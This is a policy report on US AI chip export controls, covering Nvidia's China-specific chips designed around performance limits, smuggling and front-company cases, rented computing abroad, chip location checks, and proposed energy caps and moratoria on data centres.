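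Within about a month Nvidia had a new product for China, the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023. It was an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. The H800 scored more than three times the limit on the first test, but it needed no licence.

Slow links matter because a large training run splits one model across thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. Suppose a chip with 900 GB/s links spends 80% of its time calculating and 20% waiting for data. At 400 GB/s, the waiting takes 2.25 times as long and the whole run takes 25% longer. Good engineers can avoid much of that delay by having the chips calculate and send data at the same time. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, setting aside some of each chip's processing units to manage the traffic. V3 was among the best open-weight models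 when DeepSeek released it in December 2024.

By then, BIS had changed the rule. In October 2023 it explained that chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily.

### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition, partly to simplify the calculation. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it dropped the link test and kept the performance score under a new name, total processing performance (TPP):

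TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest score among them. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs half as fast at 16 bits, so the score is the same.

BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Leaving aside some exemptions for chips not meant for data centres, the new rule restricted any chip with

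- a TPP of 4,800 or more,
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.

This time a chip had to stay clear of all three limits. About three weeks later, details emerged of three new Nvidia chips for China, bunched just below the limits, each under a different one. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% under the 2,400 limit. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.14, 2% under the 3.2 limit. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, 3.5% under the 1,600 limit.

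Oddly, the density test also meant that a small chip could need a licence when a larger, more expensive chip of the same speed did not. With a TPP of 2,368, the H20 needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre design with most of its computing power disabled.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
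|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

BIS had dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s that it had withheld from the H800.

### Memory bandwidth and inference

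Neither TPP nor performance density includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. The H20 has higher memory bandwidth than the H100.

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of that from memory to produce one token for one user. The H100 can do this 48 times a second and the H20 57 times. The H20 spends more than 17 milliseconds on the reading and less than half a millisecond on the calculations for that token, so its low TPP makes almost no difference.

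A chip can also produce tokens for many users each time it reads the model. As the number of users grows, calculation takes up more of the time, and the H100 eventually becomes faster. On these peak figures, the H20 is at least as fast until about 44 people are using the chip at once. With several hundred users, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast. This simple estimate leaves out the time real services spend reading each user's conversation from memory, which favours the H20, and processing long prompts, which takes a lot of calculation and so favours the H100.

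Training is almost all calculation. With chips running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a developer would need about 3,200 H100s or 21,000 H20s to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three months. At full speed, the H20s would also use nearly four times as much electricity per operation as the H100s.

The rule therefore limited pretraining much more than inference, which may have seemed sensible when BIS wrote it in 2023. Reasoning models appeared a year later. They generate long answers for each user and huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning, so a chip that is good at inference is also useful for that stage of training. The work the H20 was good at became more valuable even though the chip hadn't changed, which is a form of drift.

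In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion on unsold chips and commitments to suppliers.

### Compliance or gaming

Nvidia can fairly reply that it complied with the law by designing products that stayed below the limit BIS published. Regulators usually want firms to respond to a limit this way, and a carmaker that redesigns an engine to meet an emissions standard is not cheating.

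Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 only because of the export rule, since customers elsewhere could buy the full versions. The chips differed in how far they still allowed the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The H800 had less than half the H100's link speed, but DeepSeek's engineers made up for much of the loss, so the rule achieved little. The H20 had 85% less calculating speed than the H100, so a company that wanted to pretrain a frontier model with it needed far more chips, buildings and electricity. To match the H100's value for pretraining, the H20 would have had to sell for 15% of the H100's price, and it sold for a good deal more. For that use, the H20 was genuine compliance, but it was close to gaming the rule for inference, where the buyer lost little or nothing.

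Whether the buyer is worse off also depends on the comparison. A Chinese company with H20s is clearly at a disadvantage to an American company that can buy H100s, but it is better off than it would be under a total ban. Huawei's 910B, the main Chinese rival at the time, had roughly twice the H20's TPP on published estimates but less than half its memory bandwidth, so the H20 was probably the better chip for inference. A government can accept chips designed to fit the limit if it only wants to keep its own companies ahead, but probably not if it wants to deny another country a particular capability.

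Better algorithms weaken the second aim further. If their efficiency improves sixfold each year, they make up for the H20's slower calculation in about 13 months. Chinese companies then still reach the same capability, although they may not catch up with American companies, which can use the same methods on better hardware.

### Changes of policy

BIS first revised the rule in response to chips that Nvidia had designed around it, and revised it again at least partly for the same reason. Most of the changes since then have had other causes.

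| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TPP and density replace the two-part test | A800 and H800 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20's memory and links |
| July 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Policy |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Policy |
| November 2026 | TPP limit on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rented computing |

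Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes the July 2025 decision as a quiet reversal, three months after H20 sales had stopped. The government had changed its mind about who should have the chip, though the H20 was no weaker than it had been in April and BIS had found no error in its score.

It went further on 8 December 2025, when President Trump said that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. A formal rule followed in January. In a BIS statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which BIS had been keeping out of China since 2022, so the decision does not look like a correction for drift. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters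 report, instead links it to a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A chip that reaches either limit still faces a presumption of denial. In 2022, a chip had to be under only one of two limits to avoid the controls.

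The new limits fit existing products closely. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's guide, lists the MI325X at 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,800. That is 1% below the limit, about as close as the H20 was to the limit Nvidia designed it to meet. But AMD had been selling the MI325X for more than a year when BIS wrote the new rule, which names that chip and the H200 as examples of what it covers.

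BIS also made it much harder to sell another chip designed to fit the export limits, as the H20 was. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, so the limit for a chip made only for China is zero.

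Few of these chips reached China for most of 2026. By May, BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records released by a House committee and described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the approved sales as not yet shipped. In July, Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

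By then Beijing was limiting the trade as well, because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences, but that buyers had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne also repeats a report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price.

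Two days after Nvidia's announcement, BIS began applying TPP to whole data centres as well as single chips. Under the new rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses, exporters need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule measures computing power as the 2023 limits do and does not limit memory bandwidth.

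Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the administration. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. None of the three is law yet. The ban's effect will depend largely on how the final text defines a Blackwell-class chip, because a definition based on TPP alone would let Nvidia design another chip that stays under the limit, as the H20 did.

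### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States had already spent years adjusting a limit on computing speed. In the 1990s it controlled computer exports using a score called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, companies needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers, in about 50 countries, including China and Russia.

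Ordinary computers soon reached the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer because export controls applied to it. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit that July, but Congress had given itself 180 days to review any increase, so the change took effect only in January 2000. The limit rose again to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, so the limit had doubled about every 15 months.

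Buyers could get around the limit without a specially designed computer, because ordinary machines reached the same speed within a year or two. They could also link several uncontrolled computers into a cluster that did the work of a controlled one. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) was outdated and no longer a valid basis for export controls.

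BIS replaced the score in April 2006 with adjusted peak performance, which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, the specialised kind found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 to all others, because buyers could not easily reproduce a vector machine by linking ordinary computers. The new score was better suited to the scientific and weapons simulations that worried officials at the time. But AI chips do most of their work on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which the score leaves out, so BIS had to introduce another score in 2022.

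Consumer products have begun to exceed the TPP limit too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D for China, which has a TPP of about 4,700. If the limit stays the same, more gaming cards will exceed it with each new generation, and BIS will have to raise the limit, exempt the cards or restrict their sale.

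The limits of the 1990s also became less effective because buyers could find similar computers elsewhere. James argues that this has already happened with AI chips and that Chinese manufacturers now dominate their home market. The licence applications suggest otherwise, since sellers would probably not have sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips if they thought Chinese companies could get enough computing power at home.

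## Smuggled chips, front companies and rented computing

Export limits work only if the chips stay with permitted buyers, and many don't. Smugglers resell chips to buyers in China through third countries, front companies order chips from foreign factories for a hidden customer, and data centres outside China rent computing power to Chinese companies. These rentals were mostly legal until November 2026.

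### Resale through third countries

Smuggling often starts with a sale that looks legal. A company in the United States or Southeast Asia buys servers and names a permitted end user, and a broker then sends the hardware on to China. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips, so traders there can advertise openly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) counted 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces.

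Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the US tightened its chip limits in October 2023. Gregory Allen wrote in testimony to a House committee that he had found no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources had told him large operations were under way by early 2024.

By December 2026 American prosecutors had brought at least five cases against 14 defendants, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The four with published values are:

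| Case | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million in payments from China | Charges filed November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Houston | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Plea deal |
| Super Micro employees and a broker | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary, of which at least $510 million went to China | Broker pleaded guilty in November 2026, co-founder pleaded not guilty, third defendant at large |
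| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested October 2026 |

The Earthmade figure comes from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds the four cases up to about $974 million, using the smaller Super Micro figure. The larger figure would bring the total to about $3 billion. Both totals mix payments with hardware values, and much of each rests on allegations that no court has tested.

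In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly entered China. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

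### How many chips

CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The simulation included shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and working cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range from 1% to 40%.

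Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated that known and alleged smuggling cases involve chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of that total. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American officials are scrutinising the company, but the gap doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China.

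Epoch AI then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In a rough version of the calculation, if half of the 282,000 reached China and known cases are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 141,000 / 0.25, or 564,000. If known cases are a tenth, the total rises to 1.4 million, and if they are 80%, it falls to 176,000. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 and a similar range. The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

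A second model, which multiplies the number of traders in China by the volume each one sells, gives 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two models by averaging random draws from each, and acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the range. The models also share some evidence, so the combined range is probably too narrow. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, but both its estimate and Epoch AI's model of traders built on the CNAS model, so the agreement between the three is weaker support than it seems.

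Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The research group C4ADS (2026) found far less in individual records, identifying 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025 worth a total of $13.4 million.

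### The Sophgo case

In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC found that the chip matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. It stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the US government. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and Reuters reported that April that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

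According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. If each had roughly twice the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20, as published estimates for the 910B suggest, together they would match about 600,000 H100s. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The real figure would be lower because some chips fail during assembly.

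A performance limit is little help here unless the factory knows what a design is for and who will receive it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if the US government trusts the designer, or if a trusted company confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The count covers the whole package so that a designer can't get under the limit by splitting a large chip into several small ones. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

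### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing them. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally allowed this, subject to sanctions lists and some restrictions on use. Chinese companies train models in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The smuggling estimates don't include this computing power.

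The November 2026 rule addresses rentals by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to the combined total of data centres networked to work as one, and to operators that take on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators already above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

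The limit still leaves room for substantial training. About 760 H200s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each. Training one model across them would be slow, but answering users and generating attempts for reinforcement learning are easy to divide among them.

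The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. That exemption looks hard to police, because the same hardware can be used to run a recommender system or train a language model.

### The diffusion rule's country quotas

President Biden's administration had tried to limit leakage with quotas for most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in his last week in office, let the United States and 18 allies buy chips almost freely and kept near-total restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Data-centre operators that met security requirements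 could get permission for more.

A quota limits how many chips anyone can resell or rent out from a country, even if inspectors never catch a smuggler. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, more than twice one country's quota. But the rule let a company buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards the quota. Thirty front companies could have doubled a country's supply in the first year.

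Most of the rule's duties were to start on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. Chip companies had complained about lost sales and paperwork, and countries such as Poland objected to being placed below other American allies. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Because nobody enforced the quotas, there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

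The November 2026 rule instead requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and sets no quotas. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. Smugglers may reroute chips through countries not on this list. The shipments that C4ADS traced went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and India isn't on it. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

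### Location checks and inspectors

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to detect whether they have gone to a forbidden country. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server in Singapore sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out every Chinese city. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the method works as long as nobody can copy the key.

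Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the chip security bill in March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defence bill. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills, probably the same ones, but none is law yet.

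The committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger without legal training, points out that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which gives a smuggler time to prepare. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case make this a serious weakness. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would cover only chips exported after that. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass.

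Inspectors are short of money. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) calculated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $55 million a year for export enforcement. In 2025 the White House asked for $313 million for the whole agency, up from $191 million. CNAS also proposed rewards for whistleblowers, and in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create them.

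Cloud companies face new duties to know their customers. The November rule makes data centres, chip factories and exporters check whether anyone in China owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. C4ADS could not fully trace Megaspeed's complicated ownership, which suggests these checks will be difficult. In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export law to the rental of computing, but it was not among the three bills on the Senate's July list.

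### Do the controls work?

Epoch AI's percentages imply that at the end of 2025 the world had computing power equivalent to about 22 million H100s, and China about 2 million. To estimate what China would have had without controls, one can start from Nvidia's statement in November 2023 that China and other newly restricted markets had supplied 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share of the world's computing power, the comparison would be:

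| Situation at the end of 2025 | China's H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, including smuggling | 2.0 million | 9% |
| Controls with no smuggling | 1.3 million | 6% |
| No controls | 4.4 to 5.5 million | 20% to 25% |

On these figures, the controls cut China's computing power by more than half, and smuggling recovered about a fifth of what China would otherwise have lost. The last row may be too high, since Nvidia's figure included other countries and American companies have since increased their spending very quickly. Chips rented abroad would raise China's actual access above the figures in the first two rows. Even so, evasion would have to be much greater than anyone has estimated to make the controls irrelevant.

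Prices also suggest that the controls restrict China's supply of chips. One broker in Epoch AI's list sold $50 million of hardware for $103 million, and another sold $180 million for $230 million. But the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

After a change in licensing policy, legal sales could exceed all of this smuggling. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow up to a million chips into China. A million H200s would be about one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, though few licensed chips had arrived by the autumn.

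Critics say the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure for this reason in May 2025. Chinese chip manufacturing is growing. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would expand its advanced production from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027.

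The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips, but it is hard to say by how much, because China's government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022 and restricted imports of the H20 and H200 even when Washington allowed them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Separate controls on memory and chipmaking equipment hold Huawei back, so the critics' argument would become much stronger if Chinese companies learned to make enough advanced memory themselves.

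## Energy and power caps on data centres

A smuggled chip uses as much electricity as a legal one, so a limit on electricity would restrict AI computing even where export controls had failed. It would also cover inference, which training-compute thresholds leave out. But most people who want such limits worry much more about electricity bills, water and air pollution than about what AI models can do.

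The proposals take three forms. An energy ceiling would cap the electricity that all AI computing in a country uses in a year, measured in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site limit caps the power that one data centre can draw at any moment, measured in megawatts (MW). A site that draws 20 MW constantly uses about 175 GWh a year. A moratorium pauses construction of new data centres, often only those above a certain size.

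### Moratoria and megawatt limits

No country is known to have set an energy ceiling for AI. Singapore came closest by limiting data centres of every kind. Its government stopped approving new ones in 2019, when they used roughly 7% of the country's electricity, and ended the pause in January 2022. It has rationed new capacity since then, starting with about 80 MW shared among four operators in 2023. The pause protected Singapore's grid, but many developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. Malaysia is now one of the places where Chinese companies train models on rented chips.

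In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium bill in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, as the Senate bill is titled, would stop anyone building or upgrading a site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It would also cover any site above 20 MW that has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts (kW) to a single rack of servers.

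Unusually, this bill is partly about AI risk. Its findings quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The moratorium would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers, and ensured that new data centres did not raise household bills or harm the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would limit leakage.

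The moratorium bill has not come close to passing. In July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a House committee was not considering a moratorium when it took up data-centre energy. The House instead passed a bill requiring state regulators to consider charging data centres for the electricity they use, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). On 17 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, a group of House Democrats called for the moratorium again. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026) quotes one of them, Chellie Pingree, on energy prices, the strain on the grid, and dirty air and water. Supporters will have to reintroduce the moratorium bill when the new Congress meets in January.

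Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. Its legislature voted to stop permits for data centres larger than 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. The bill's backers were well short of the votes to override her, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills agreed that a moratorium was appropriate, given the effects of large data centres on the environment and electricity rates elsewhere. But she objected that the bill made no exception for a popular project in the town of Jay, according to Maine Morning Star's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026).

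Local voters have gone further. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and only one town voted in the industry's favour, according to reports collected in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures included bans, megawatt caps, zoning decisions and advisory votes, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

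| Proposal | Limit | Main concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pause | No new data centres | Electricity, land, carbon | Ended January 2022, followed by rationing |
| US moratorium bill | AI "at scale", or above 20 MW with dense racks or liquid cooling | AI risk, jobs, bills, environment | Passed by neither chamber |
| Maine's moratorium | Above 20 MW, until November 2027 | Environment, electricity rates | Vetoed April 2026 |
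| US local measures | From advisory votes to bans | Bills, pollution | Nearly all went against data centres |

A data centre's power draw is close to a direct measure of the strain on a town's grid, but it is only a proxy for compute, which is already a crude proxy for the risk from AI.

### How much compute a gigawatt-hour buys

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, or 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, therefore takes

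10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 69 million chip-hours. The chip draws up to 0.7 kW, and its share of the server, network and cooling brings that to about 1.4 kW. The energy for the run is

69 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 97 GWh,

about as much as 9,000 American homes use in a year. More efficient hardware needs less:

| Hardware | Energy for 10^26 FLOP | Time at a 20 MW site |
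|---|---|---|
| H100 | 97 GWh | 203 days |
| 2.5 times as efficient | 39 GWh | 81 days |
| 6.25 times as efficient | 16 GWh | 32 days |

So a company could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under seven months at a site small enough for Maine's bill to allow.

Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a 2.5-fold improvement takes a little under three years. Nvidia's published specifications suggest a slightly slower pace of 30% a year. At peak 16-bit speed, the A100 of 2020 performs 0.78 trillion operations a second per watt, the H100 of 2022 1.4 trillion, and the B200 of 2024 about 2.25 trillion.

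Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also nearly halves a developer's energy use without changing its compute total.

Better algorithms reduce the energy further. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, the energy needed falls by a factor of 8.4 a year (6 × 1.4), or nearly 600 over three years. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, the energy needed still falls about 74-fold over three years. The capability allowed under a fixed energy cap therefore grows faster than under a fixed compute threshold.

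An energy cap avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. Lawyers can argue about whether a model's compute total includes failed experiments, reinforcement learning or the generation of synthetic data, but the electricity used for all three is metered.

### The rebound effect

More efficient chips don't necessarily reduce electricity use. When computing becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the electricity saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons gave the best-known early account in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

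If efficiency improves by a factor of k while computing grows by a factor of u, energy use is multiplied by u/k. If k is 2.5 and u is 4, energy use rises by 60%.

Lower electricity costs per operation can't explain much of that growth. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 97 GWh costs $6.8 million, about a tenth of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for renting the chips. Making the chips 2.5 times as efficient would cut the total cost by only about 6%. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, which has a stronger effect. Heim and Koessler's estimate that work per dollar doubles every 2.1 years implies an improvement of 39% a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure for energy efficiency. A dollar spent on computing therefore uses about as much energy as before, and total consumption rises with spending. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, so their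 energy use would nearly triple each year despite better chips.

Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the computing work done in the world's data centres grew about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew only 6%. Much of the efficiency gain came from moving work out of small, inefficient server rooms, which companies can do only once. Electricity use by American data centres rose from about 58,000 GWh in 2014 to 176,000 GWh in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

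When an energy cap is binding, efficiency gains cannot raise energy use, so they all go into more computing. The cap still protects the grid, but these gains weaken it as a way to slow AI. The cap also gives developers a stronger reason to buy the newest chips early.

### Power usage effectiveness

Some governments regulate how efficiently a data centre uses energy instead of how much it uses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a site that used all its energy for computing would score 1.0. Singapore required a PUE of 1.3 or lower in its 2023 round, and Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a limit of 1.2 for data centres opening from July 2026.

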